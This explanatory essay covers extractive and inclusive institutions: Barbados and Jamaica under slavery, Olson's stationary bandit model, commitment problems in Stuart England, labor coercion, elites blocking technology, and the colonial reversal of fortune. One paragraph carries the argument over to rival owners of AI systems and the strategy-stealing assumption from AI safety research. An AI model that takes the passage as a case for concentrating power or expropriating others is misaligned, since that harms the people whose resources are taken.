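# Extractive and inclusive institutions, and whether respecting others' rights slows growth

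## What are extractive and inclusive institutions, and why might respecting rights cost growth?

In economics, institutions are the laws, political arrangements and enforced customs that set people's incentives and limit the use of power. Economists study them largely to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on this gap. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) put average income per head in the 12 richest countries at about 63 times that in the 11 poorest, after adjusting for price differences. The three laureates argue that countries grow rich when most people can keep what they earn and build, and stay poor when a small elite can take it from them. Other scholars, among them Jared Diamond and Jeffrey Sachs, give more weight to geography, including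 climate, disease and access to the sea.

Acemoglu uses the word "institutions" broadly. Economic institutions include property rights, contract law, dispute resolution, market regulation and public schooling. Political institutions determine who holds power and what limits them. How officials interpret and enforce a law matters as much as its text, so a constitution that guarantees property rights does little good if judges always rule in favor of the president's relatives.

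The terms "extractive" and "inclusive" classify institutions by whom they protect. In *Reversal of Fortune*, a 2002 study of former European colonies, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson called institutions extractive if they concentrate power in a small elite and leave most of the population at high risk of expropriation. Expropriation means taking property, labor or income from its owner without consent and without fair payment. Seizing a farm is expropriation, and so is forcing a man to work in a silver mine. Taxation can also become expropriation. The Kingdom of Kongo, for example, collected a tax whenever the king's beret fell off, according to Acemoglu and Robinson in *Why Nations Fail* (2012).

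Inclusive institutions, by contrast, give a broad cross-section of society secure property, freedom of occupation and a say in politics. The 2002 study called a similar cluster "institutions of private property", with two requirements. Property must be secure, so that people with a chance to produce something expect to receive the returns, and that security must extend to a broad cross-section of society, because many of the people with the skills and ideas to invest will not belong to the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson later added an unbiased legal system, public services that let people trade on equal terms, and the freedom to start a business or choose a career.

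They also classified political institutions, calling them inclusive only if power is widely shared and the state is strong enough to keep order, and extractive otherwise. Somalia and North Korea both count as extractive under this definition, though Somalia has no central authority and rival clans there check one another with guns. No small elite runs Somalia the way the Communist Party runs North Korea, so the 2002 definition is better for asking whether taking from people helps growth.

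Neither requirement in the 2002 definition involves prosperity, so a country could be both extractive and rich, and at least one was. If economists instead called a country extractive because it was poor, the claim that extraction causes poverty would be true by definition and could not be tested.

### Barbados, where property was safe

Acemoglu and Robinson use the English government's 1680 census of Barbados, its sugar colony in the Caribbean, to show why secure property is not enough. About 60,000 people lived on the island, and almost 39,000 of them were enslaved Africans. The 175 largest sugar planters owned most of the enslaved people and most of the land.

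The planters' property was very safe. One planter could sell land or enslaved people to another and count on a court to enforce the contract. This is unsurprising, since 29 of the island's 40 judges and justices of the peace were large planters. The eight most senior military officers were also large planters. Barbados would have rated highly on any measure that considered only how well it protected owners.

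But roughly two-thirds of the population owned nothing, not even their own labor. They could not choose an occupation, invest or start a business, and they had no reason to use their talents. Barbados therefore met the requirement of security but not that of breadth, partly because the rights that the courts secured for the planters included their hold over everyone else.

Barbados was also rich by economists' usual measure, output per head. Eltis (1995), in *The Total Product of Barbados, 1664–1701*, estimated that the island's output per head in the later 1600s was one-third to two-thirds above that of England and Wales. He reconstructed this figure from trade statistics and customs books, using the share of workers in the export trades to get from exports to total production. Still, the margin is large, and it is evidence against the view that extraction always means low output.

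Acemoglu and colleagues accept that cases like this exist. They reason that when the best investments are in land, an elite that owns the land and commands the labor has fairly good incentives to raise output, and excluding everyone else "may not matter too much" for production. They argue that the damage comes later, when growth starts to depend on investment and ideas from people outside the elite. So the claim to test is that extraction holds back growth when production needs something that the victims can withhold.

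### Output, elite income and welfare

Barbados looks like a success or a horror depending on what one measures. It is easy to confuse a society's total output, the income of its elite, and the welfare of everyone who lives there.

Jamaica, another British sugar island, has unusually good figures for all of this. One writer in 1756 called it the richest colony under British government, while Benjamin Franklin thought slave colonies were places of great poverty. Burnard, Panza and Williamson (2017), in *Sugar and slaves*, estimated the income of each group on the island in 1774 and calculated how many baskets of bare necessities it would buy. An owner of a sugar estate could buy 247, a free unskilled laborer 1.56, and a white pauper 0.94. For an enslaved person the figure was 0.41, less than half of what a free white person needed for subsistence. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality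 that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), was 0.75, compared with 0.52 in England and 0.38 in the middle colonies of North America.

Burnard and colleagues then compare Jamaica with a theoretical ceiling on inequality, where an elite takes everything above what the majority needs to survive. Inequality in Jamaica was above this ceiling, and the planters could keep it there only because they kept importing captives to replace those who died.

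Nearly all the research on institutions and growth is about output per head. Acemoglu and colleagues say explicitly that by prosperity in 1500 they mean production relative to population, not the living conditions of the masses. So "extraction slows growth" and "extraction is terrible for its victims" are separate claims, and the second can be true where the first is false. Slavery in Jamaica in 1774 would still deserve condemnation if the island's output had been the highest in the world.

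An elite's income can also rise while total output falls. Suppose people produce 100 when the elite takes a fifth of what they make, so the elite gets 20 and everyone else keeps 80. Now suppose the elite takes three-fifths, people work and invest less, and output falls to 50. The society is half as rich, but the elite gets 30, so it will defend the arrangement even if it understands that it makes the society poorer. If the elite goes on to take nine-tenths and output drops to 15, its income falls to 13.5, less than it got by taking a fifth.

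Acemoglu draws this as a curve, with the well-being of the rich on one axis and that of the poor on the other. Along most of the curve, the rich gain as the poor lose. At the far end it bends back, and further taking hurts both groups. An elite would do better to stop before the bend, but Acemoglu argues that an elite with no checks on its power may be unable to make a believable promise to stop, so people hold back effort and investment in advance and the whole society ends up on the part of the curve where both groups lose.

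Acemoglu and Robinson use Joseph Mobutu, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, as an example of a ruler who prospered while his country grew poorer, as the Congo did for almost the whole of his rule. He built a palace in his home town, with an airport long enough for Concorde, which he often rented for trips to Europe. A richer Congo would have had more to tax, but they argue that the reforms needed for growth would also have moved income and power to other people, and Mobutu might well have ended up worse off.

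### Is restraint a cost or an investment?

There are two opposed intuitions about what all this means for growth, and both have something to them.

One argument is that taking lets a group gain wealth without paying for it. A group that seizes a rival's land can spend the proceeds on more production, or on soldiers to take more. The colonial elites of Barbados and Latin America did roughly this, using the fortunes they extracted to fund the forces that protected their monopoly of power. A competitor who respects other people's property has to buy what these groups steal. On this view, a society that respects others' rights should expect to lose ground to one that doesn't.

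According to the other view, taking what people produce removes their reason to produce it. The farmers of the Kongo learned about the plow from Europeans but mostly did not adopt it, because the king and his nobles would have taken any extra crop. Many moved their villages away from the roads to escape plunderers and slave traders, which also took them farther from markets. A ruler who could have credibly promised to leave them alone would have had more productive subjects and, perhaps, more revenue.

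Much of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of wealth. The free-gain view works best for wealth that already exists, such as gold in a vault or grain in a barn, or that the taker can produce alone or by force. The other view works best for wealth that depends on someone else's willing effort. If people resent the theft, next year's harvest might be lost, and a machine that nobody has invented yet almost certainly will be. Most real economies contain both kinds of wealth, in proportions that change with technology, so the question can't be settled without evidence.

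The same question arises with artificial intelligence. Suppose a few rival companies or states own AI systems that do most productive work, and one of these owners refuses to expropriate anyone. That owner may fall behind the others. It may also keep up, if for every strategy a ruthless owner can use to gain resources, there is a counterpart an honest owner can use. This idea is behind what AI safety researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption.

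### How to read the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from regressions. A regression finds the line that best fits a set of points, where each point here is a country. The coefficient is the slope of that line, or how much the outcome differs on average between countries one unit apart on the other variable. The standard error, usually given in parentheses after the coefficient, measures how far off the estimate could be by chance. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with any value within two standard errors of the estimate.

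Economists usually convert incomes to logarithms before comparing them, because a gap of $1,000 matters far more in a poor country than in a rich one, and equal differences in logs correspond to equal ratios. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. For small gaps, one log point is nearly one percent. For large gaps, this approximation is less accurate, and the ratio has to be calculated by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the difference in logs.

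Acemoglu and colleagues compared the share of people living in towns with income per head across countries in 1900. The coefficient was 0.038, with a standard error of 0.006. A country with 10 percentage points more of its people in towns therefore had log income 0.38 higher on average, which made it about 46 percent richer (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46). Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 30 to 65 percent. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the growth of towns raised incomes or the reverse.

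One common measure of institutions is constraint on the executive, meaning how far law and rival bodies limit what a ruler can do. WeSISpedia's entry *Executive Constraints Concept. Polity IV* notes that the ruler may be one person or a group. The scale runs from 1 (unlimited authority) through 3 (slight to moderate limits) and 5 (substantial limits) to 7, where some other body equals or outranks the executive. The score doesn't depend on who imposes the limits, so a government could score high because an assembly made up entirely of slaveholders tightly constrained its governor.

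Another yardstick is the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which covers contract enforcement, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. On its original scale the average country scores 0, the standard deviation is 1, and scores run from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, as Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain. A one-point gap is thus a big one. (In December 2025 the Bank recalculated the whole series and added a 0–100 scale, so newer figures may not match older ones.)

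Acemoglu regressed log income per head in recent years on this index, using the original series. The slope is 0.92, with a standard error of 0.05, so a country that scores one point higher is, on average, about two and a half times as rich. The index statistically accounts for 56 percent of the variation in log income across countries.

The relationship is strong, but it is only a correlation. Good courts may make countries rich, but rich countries can also better afford good courts, and something else, such as climate or a long history of schooling, may produce both. The figures also compare income levels at one moment, so they are only indirect evidence about growth, since a country's income reflects its past growth. The index is based on perceptions from surveys and expert ratings, which Jiang and colleagues warn can reflect expectations and recent events. An expert who rates a country's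 courts usually knows whether the country is rich, and this may influence the score.

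## Why would taking from people make a society poorer?

Taking from people makes a whole society poorer when it changes what people do next. A farmer may plant less, or work badly under guard, and a king may forbid a new machine because it would make other people rich enough to challenge him. Economists have analyzed each of these responses, and their analyses also show when taking does little damage.

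### How much should a bandit take?

The economist Mancur Olson came to this question while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) calls White Wolf a "roving bandit" and Feng a "stationary" one. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next gang would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and robs the same people every year, so he collects more in the long run if he leaves them a reason to produce.

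McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a formal theory. A much simpler model in the same spirit needs only a few lines. Suppose investors put in an amount of capital K and produce output K^a, where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, one percent more capital gives about half a percent more output. Each unit of capital costs r, which is what it could have earned elsewhere. The ruler takes a share t of the output, so investors choose K to maximize

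(1 − t)K^a − rK.

They add capital until the last unit earns what it costs, so a(1 − t)K^(a−1) = r. Solving for K and substituting it into K^a gives output proportional to (1 − t)^(a/(1−a)). The ruler collects t times this output. If he raises t a little, he gets a larger share of a smaller total. The gain and the loss cancel when 1/t = [a/(1 − a)]/(1 − t), which simplifies to t = 1 − a.

The letter K can stand for more than capital. It can be any willingly supplied input, meaning labor, skill, capital or ideas whose owners can withhold them if they expect to be robbed. The number a measures how much production depends on such inputs. With a = 0.5, and with output and capital both set to 100 when the ruler takes nothing, the results are:

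| Share taken | Capital invested | Output | Ruler's take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 56 | 75 | 18.75 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 6 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half of output, which cuts output to half of what it would be with no taking. Some of the missing output isn't a loss to society, because the capital that investors hold back goes to other uses. After paying for capital, investors' profit falls from 50 to 12.5. The ruler gets 25 of the 37.5 they lose, and the remaining 12.5 is society's loss.

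If a is 0.75, the ruler's best share is a quarter, and output falls to 42. If a is 0.25, his best share is three-quarters, but output falls only to 63. So a ruler who depends more on willing investors takes a smaller share but reduces output more. As a approaches zero, he can take nearly everything and lose almost no output, which is why a will matter so much for full automation.

The model also explains why roving bandits are worse than a single ruler. If two rulers tax the same people, and each sets his rate without regard for the other's losses, each takes a third of output. Output drops to 33, and together they collect 22, less than one ruler would collect alone. With nine rulers, the combined tax is 90 percent and output is 10. Azfar and McGuire (2001) note in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that competing warlords and their subjects would both gain if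 the warlords merged into a single autocracy.

A secure autocrat also has some reason to build things. Olson calls this an "encompassing interest", and its strength depends on the ruler's share of society's income. If he collects a third of any increase in income, he'll pay for roads and courts until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to national income. He won't build a road that returns two dollars for each dollar spent, even though it would make the country richer.

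A ruling majority has a larger stake in national income than an autocrat, because its members also earn money in the market. In Olson's example, an autocrat taxes at one-third, and the last dollar he collects lowers national income by three dollars. That costs him a dollar of other tax revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that earned a third of the national income would lose that dollar and a dollar of its own earnings, so it would stop at a lower rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market earnings would not redistribute anything to itself.

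By the same logic, narrow interests have less reason to limit what they take. A lobby whose members earn 1 percent of national income has a reason to keep seeking transfers until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains. A handful of rival families, each with its own monopoly, could therefore do more harm than one greedy king. Elections don't remove the problem if small groups can capture particular policies.

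Adding a kinder government underneath a greedy one doesn't help much either. Azfar and McGuire consider a dictator who lets a province elect its own government, with power to tax and spend. They show that a local government that cared only about its citizens would choose to do neither, because the dictator's tax rate is already so high that people would lose more in production from any further tax than they'd gain from what it paid for.

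### Why would anyone believe a promise to take only half?

The model assumes that the ruler sets his share first and sticks to it. But suppose he promises to take half, investors believe him, and output is 50. Once the mills are built and the crop is harvested, he can take all 50 instead of the 25 he promised.

Economists use the term "hold-up" for demanding a larger share once someone has made an investment they can't withdraw. Investors who expect a ruler to do this don't invest, so the ruler gets nothing. He would gladly bind himself not to take more, but he faces the commitment problem, which is a powerful party's inability to make a believable promise not to take later.

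A ruler who expects a long reign can have a financial reason to keep his word. Suppose investors have to put in new capital each year and will never trust him again if he cheats them. Cheating then brings him an extra 25 this year but costs him 25 in every later year. He gains nothing overall by cheating if he values next year's income at least half as much as this year's and discounts each further year at the same rate.

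A more impatient ruler can still make a believable promise, but only to take a larger share. If next year's income is worth only a quarter as much to him as this year's, the lowest share he can credibly promise to take is 75 percent, because at that rate he would gain little by seizing the rest. Output is then 25 and he collects 18.75. Everyone would be better off if he took half, but his subjects wouldn't believe a promise to stop there.

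A ruler who expects to be gone in a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and by printing money or refusing to pay his debts. Olson thought this was why subjects might sincerely wish a king a long life. Even a patient autocrat has trouble reassuring people, because he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to a promise, and his successor might be less patient. Hereditary monarchy may have survived partly because it gave kings a reason to care about what happened after their reigns.

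Seventeenth-century England is the standard historical case. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how the Stuart kings treated their lenders. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent, and didn't repay the lenders until 1628. In 1672 it partly repudiated a debt of more than £1 million.

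Reputation had failed to restrain these kings and some of their predecessors. North and Weingast point to Edward I, who confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, when he no longer needed their loans because Italian merchants could lend him more. War could have a similar effect, since a king who might lose his throne next month has little reason to protect his credit.

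After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans. In 1694, lenders to the government formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. If the government stopped paying the Bank, it would lose its main source of new loans.

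Parliament could have begun taking people's property as the Crown had. North and Weingast argue that it didn't because its members represented people with property, and because Crown, Parliament and courts could each obstruct the others. King William had reason to accept these limits, since Parliament had dethroned two monarchs within living memory and now gave him enough money to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from under 3 percent of national output to around 40 percent.

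Critics have concentrated on interest rates. If lenders suddenly trusted the government, it should have been able to borrow cheaply. But its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, cost 14 percent, when Holland could borrow at about 4 percent. Rates fell to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and reached 3 percent only in the 1730s. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution of 1688 and tended to move with Dutch ones. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), studied private returns on land and similar assets from 1540 onward and found no visible effect of the revolution, which suggests that private property in England was already fairly safe.

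North and Weingast's partial answer is that the government was borrowing vastly more than before, which would normally have raised its interest rate.

However, lenders may also have lent because the government had more money, since Parliament had agreed to raise enough tax to cover the payments. The English case is therefore good evidence that limits on a ruler can help him borrow, but much weaker evidence that those limits caused ordinary people to invest more. The limits also protected only the people whom Parliament represented, much as the courts of Barbados protected planters.

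### What can force get out of a worker?

Someone who takes a share of what workers earn faces the same problem as the tax-collecting ruler. In the model in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture, workers choose how hard to work after allowing for what the elite will take. The share that makes the elite richest is φ/(1 + φ), where φ measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. If φ is 1, halving the reward halves a worker's effort at a given wage, and the elite's best share is half. If φ is 4, halving the reward cuts effort by about 16 percent, and the best share is four-fifths. Effort here includes learning a skill, and a worker can also reduce it by leaving for work that the elite can't reach.

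Slavery and serfdom are attempts to take away that choice, but they have their own costs, including guards. Olson suggests that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to pay for guarding him. With farming, a captive could.

How well force works depends on the task. Stefano Fenoaltea, in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. An overseer can easily see when a man digging a ditch slows down, and can punish him on the spot. It's harder to see whether someone is pruning a vine well, and by the time the damage appears, it may be hard to tell who caused it. Fear also makes people clumsy, and a resentful worker with valuable tools or animals has many ways to take revenge. So Fenoaltea expected slave owners to use pain to get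 simple, hard labor, and rewards, including the hope of freedom, to get careful work.

Enslaved people did plenty of skilled work in ancient Rome and the Americas, which is consistent with Fenoaltea's theory if their owners offered them something in return. It would be evidence against the theory if owners regularly got delicate work from people by threats alone. Under the theory, extraction can also be very productive where the main crop needs gangs of people doing repetitive tasks under supervision, as sugar did.

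In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky asked when it pays employers to use force. In their model, an employer spends money on "guns" to make refusing a job worse for the worker, and can then offer him less. Coerced workers work harder in this model, because the employer can demand more effort without paying as much for it. Total welfare still falls, since the worker loses more than the employer gains.

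Their model also helps explain why a shortage of workers can lead to either more coercion or less. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, serfdom declined in the west, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives employers more reason to use force. But it also gives workers better places to escape to, such as towns that need labor, which makes force less profitable. Whether coercion increases or decreases depends on which effect is larger.

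Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that force works less well in industries where workers have to invest in skills that are useful only to their current employer. This is another form of the hold-up problem, because someone who expects his master to take everything he earns has no reason to spend years getting better at the job. An overseer can't tell what skills he could have learned but didn't. Comparisons within countries can be used to estimate how large these losses are in practice.

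### Why would an elite block a new machine?

Even when people are willing to invest, an elite can stop them. Acemoglu calls elites "economic losers" if they resist growth to protect their income and "political losers" if they resist it to protect their power.

Economic losers are people who lose money from a change, such as the owner of a protected monopoly when a competitor arrives with a better machine. If the machine makes the whole country richer, the winners could in principle pay him for his loss and still come out ahead, but the state may have no way to collect that payment without doing more damage. So he uses his influence to keep the machine out. Ordinary workers can also try to keep machines out. The Luddites, among them skilled handloom weavers, resisted new textile machines in nineteenth-century England, but the government crushed them.

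Political losers can resist a new technology even when it would make them money. Suppose an elite gets 10 a year now. With the technology it would get 12 a year while it stayed in power, but there's an even chance that the upheaval would remove it after the first year, leaving it with 4 a year. Its expected income from the second year on is then 8 a year. It gains 2 in the first year and loses an average of 2 in every later year, so it will block the technology if it values a unit of income next year more than half as much as a unit this year.

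This conflicts with Olson's advice about long-lived kings. Patience makes a ruler less likely to rob his investors, but more likely to block a change that might eventually remove him. Acemoglu also concludes that elites may accept reform more readily when they feel secure. A long reign is therefore good for some kinds of investment and bad for others, and there is no general reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

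The Habsburg and Russian Empires are the best-known examples of resistance, as officials in both thought railways and factories were likely to bring discontent or even revolution. *Why Nations Fail* recounts that the Habsburg government banned new factories in Vienna from 1802 to 1811, and that Emperor Francis I rejected a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. In 1849 Russia banned new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow. Friedrich von Gentz, a senior Habsburg official, asked "How could we otherwise rule over them?" when explaining why the government did not want the masses to become well-off and independent.

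Officials rarely state the political motive so openly, which makes the examples valuable. They don't show how much the bans slowed growth, since both empires had other obstacles to industry. The resistance also didn't last. Russia built railways much faster after it lost the Crimean War in 1856, which suggests its rulers came to fear foreign armies more than their own workers.

Even a government that wants new technology may have trouble getting it if people are afraid to displease their superiors, because they will try fewer things without any ban on ideas. Acemoglu cites a study of Chinese universities that he wrote with two colleagues, which found that researchers appear to change their topics to please the deans and party officials who control money and promotions.

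### Why do elites choose arrangements that make the country poorer?

Acemoglu gave three motives in an earlier paper, *Modeling Inefficient Institutions* (2006). Elites may want to raise revenue, keep wages and other input prices low, or hold on to power. Only the revenue motive fits the stationary bandit well, since it gives the elite a reason to stop when taking more would reduce its revenue.

In the earlier example, a ruler who took everything from independent farmers would collect nothing, which gives him a reason to stop. But if the people in power own large farms and mines, they may have no such reason, because the ruined farmers will have to come to them for work and will accept low wages. They can profit from taxing a competitor out of business even if the tax raises no money.

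In the later nineteenth century, many Black farmers in what is now South Africa were prospering and starting to compete with white ones. According to Acemoglu's lecture, British and Dutch colonists disliked the competition, but cared even more that successful farmers would not work cheaply on white-owned farms and in mines. They took land from the Black population to impoverish it and secure cheap labor.

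The wish to keep power can lead to even greater destruction. On the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, Dutch colonists wanted a monopoly on nutmeg and mace. The islanders lived in self-governing city-states and also sold to other merchants. The Dutch decided they could not control the islanders, so they destroyed a society of experienced growers and traders and brought in people they could command to work on plantations.

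Still, if better institutions would make the country richer, the population could offer to pay the elite to accept them, and everyone could gain. This follows from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will make deals that benefit them all. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argued that the bargain fails because nobody stands above the government to enforce it. The elite could take the payment and go back to its old ways if it stayed in power, and the new rulers could stop paying if it gave power up.

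Acemoglu's Nobel lecture combines these arguments in what he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier. This is the first section's curve of rich people's well-being against poor people's, with the society's choice of technology added. It shows the best a society can do for one group, given how well off the other is. A simple transfer, such as a fixed tax on each person, moves the society along the curve without changing how hard anyone works. A choice of technology can also move it along the curve, since machines that replace workers tend to favor the people who own them.

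Taking a larger share of people's earnings is worse because it discourages effort. The curve moves inward, leaving less to divide however the society divides it. The elite can still be better off at its favored end of the smaller curve than in the middle of the larger one. It would do best at its favored end of the larger curve, but an elite that is an economic loser has no way to get there, and one that is a political loser doesn't expect to be allowed to stay.

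The impatient ruler in the earlier example ended up on the backward-bending part of the curve, where both groups lose. He collected 18.75 instead of 25 because nobody would have believed a promise to take less.

One way for elites to make their promises more believable is to give up some of their power to take. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why elites have sometimes extended the vote peacefully. When the poor are organized and threatening revolt, the rich can promise them a better deal, but everyone knows the rich may break that promise once the crowds go home. The vote is harder to take back, so extending it can prevent a revolt when a promise would not.

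## Did the places that were rich in 1500 become poor?

In 1500 the Aztecs, the Incas and many of the peoples of India lived in some of the richest societies in the world. The lands that are now the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had few or no towns, and most of their people did little farming. By the end of the twentieth century these four countries, which economists call the neo-Europes, were about ten times as rich as the countries that now occupy the lands of the old empires. This is evidence against the view that climate and location fix a country's income, because neither changed much over that period. Extraction may explain the reversal, since conquerors gain most from it where there are many people and much wealth to take.

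In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether the same contrast appears across former European colonies. They chose colonies because conquest disrupted institutions, which usually change slowly. They left out China, which was never formally a colony, and countries such as Iran and Syria, where they judged European rule too brief. Including these countries barely changes the results.

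### Towns and crowds as evidence of income

Nobody kept national accounts in 1500, so Acemoglu and colleagues used two stand-ins for income per head. One is urbanization, the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. Townspeople don't grow most of their own food, so a large urban population needs farmers who produce more than they eat and transport to bring in the surplus.

The other measure is population density, the number of people per square kilometer of arable land. They acknowledge that it's a weaker guide to prosperity. A productive region can feed more people, but a region can also be poor because it has more people than its land can comfortably feed, as the economist Thomas Malthus feared. They used density partly because it covers 91 former colonies instead of 41, including those in sub-Saharan Africa, where the records of early towns are poor.

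The figures for 1500 are rough. For ten of the 41 countries, including Uruguay and the United States, Acemoglu and colleagues set urbanization at zero because the historian Paul Bairoch had found no real towns there. Seven more countries have his estimate of 3 percent for places with a little town life. All seven Central American countries share a regional figure of 9.2 percent. The population density data are rough too. Ten West African countries share one number, and Acemoglu and colleagues use the United States' density for Singapore and Hong Kong.

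Random errors in such figures would normally push a coefficient toward zero, so they are more likely to hide a reversal than to create one. Errors correlated with present-day income would be worse, because they could create a false reversal. Acemoglu and colleagues tried lower estimates of urbanization for the Andes, Central America, North Africa and India, and still found the reversal.

### How large was the reversal?

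Across the 41 former colonies, the regression of log income per head in 1995 on the percentage of people living in towns in 1500 has a slope of −0.078 (standard error 0.026). A country where that percentage was 10 points lower therefore had, on average, about 2.2 times the income per head in 1995 (e^0.78 ≈ 2.2).

For log population density, the slope is −0.38, with a standard error of 0.06. Because both variables are in logs, 10 percent more people per square kilometer in 1500 goes with about 4 percent less income today. The area that is now Bolivia was about seven times as densely settled as Argentina, which implies that Argentina should now be about twice as rich. (The paper says three times, but 7^0.38 is about 2.1.)

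The table shows how these slopes change with the sample or the comparison, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or comparison | Urbanization in 1500 | Log density in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| All former colonies with data | −0.078 (0.026) | −0.38 (0.06) |
| The Americas only | −0.053 (0.029) | −0.25 (0.09) |
| Allowing for differences between continents | −0.083 (0.030) | −0.26 (0.05) |
| Allowing for distance from the equator | −0.072 (0.025) | −0.33 (0.06) |
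| Without the neo-Europes | −0.046 (0.026) | −0.32 (0.06) |

A country that is unusually rich in one century, partly through luck, will probably be closer to the average in a later one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It would shrink a rich country's lead but wouldn't make the country poorer than average.

In 1500, Uruguay had no towns, while about 9.2 percent of Guatemala's people lived in towns. In 1900, each percentage point of urbanization was associated with 0.038 higher log income. If the same relationship held in 1500, Guatemala's log income was 0.038 × 9.2 ≈ 0.35 higher than Uruguay's, making Guatemala about 42 percent richer.

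The slope of −0.078 predicts that Uruguay's log income is now higher than Guatemala's by 0.078 × 9.2 ≈ 0.72, which makes Uruguay about 105 percent richer. This is close to the actual gap in 1995 and larger than Guatemala's lead in 1500. Under regression to the mean, Guatemala would still be slightly richer, or the two would be about equal.

Countries that Europe never colonized had no such reversal. Among 43 of them, including the European countries, those with a larger share of their people in towns in 1500 tend to be richer now, with a slope of 0.068 and a standard error of 0.023. Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, quoted in *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*, found that worldwide, the relationship between population density in 1500 and modern income is roughly zero. They treat this as a weakness of the thesis. The finding rules out a general law that rich places become poor,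 but Acemoglu and colleagues claim only that something unusual happened in the colonies.

A reversal can also happen without overseas colonization. In *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic*, Olsson and Paik used carbon-dated sites to work out when farming began across Europe and its neighbors, and found that the regions that took it up earliest are now poorer than those that took it up later. This reversal took place over a far longer period, so it doesn't contradict the colonial explanation, but it does mean that a reversal alone is weak evidence of what caused it.

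### Why would crowded places get worse institutions?

In densely settled places, a small group of arriving Europeans could force people to work in mines and on plantations. Often they could also take over an existing system of taxes or tribute, as the British did in India and the French in Vietnam. To keep the money coming in, they concentrated political power in a few hands.

In sparsely settled places, colonists had hardly anyone to force to work. A large Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires in 1536, but the few people nearby moved from place to place, and the expedition couldn't enslave enough of them to grow food. The Spaniards began to starve, abandoned the town and went upriver to what is now Paraguay, where they enslaved a larger farming population. Europeans colonized Argentina later, with more settlers and little forced labor.

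Empty land also gave Europeans room to settle in large numbers, while many densely settled areas had malaria and yellow fever, which killed newcomers. Settlers had to live under the colony's laws, so they had reason to want good ones. Poorer settlers demanded rights at least as strong as those they had at home. For example, smallholders grew sugar in Queensland, Australia, while enslaved Africans grew it in Brazil and the Caribbean.

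The Caribbean is a less clear case. Its islands were fairly densely settled in 1500, but European diseases soon killed much of the population. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the dense population may have first led to extractive institutions there, or that the soil and climate were so good for sugar that planters brought in enslaved workers to replace those who had died. If sugar was the reason, the crop mattered more than the population in 1500.

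This account can be true even if neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had inclusive institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues think the change may have come more from new rights in previously poor places than from any decline in the rich ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the link between population density in 1500 and institutions using a 0–10 rating of how safe investments were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. Across 75 former colonies, the slope on log density is −0.37, with a standard error of 0.10. A place with ten times the density scores about 0.85 points lower, a bit more than half a standard deviation. Denser places also had weaker constraints on the executive in their first year of independence, so the difference isn't just a product of recent politics. When the researchers used the death rates of early European settlers to isolate the effect of institutions, they found no clear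 sign that density in 1500 affected modern income in any other way.

But the rating covers the risk that a government will seize foreign investors' property. A country could treat a foreign mining company well and its own farmers badly. The rating is therefore a better measure of how secure property rights are than of how widely they are shared, though the theory depends on both.

### Why did it take 250 years?

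In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, the American colonies with few towns in 1500 overtook India and the more urban American colonies only between about 1750 and 1850. If plunder or European diseases had directly caused this reversal, it should have appeared soon after Spain conquered the Aztecs and Incas in the early sixteenth century. In 1750, India still produced more industrial goods per person than the future United States, by 7 to 4 on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100.

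They attribute the delay to the timing of industrialization. An elite could run sugar estates and silver mines with forced labor, but early industry needed money and ideas from small farmers, craftsmen and merchants.

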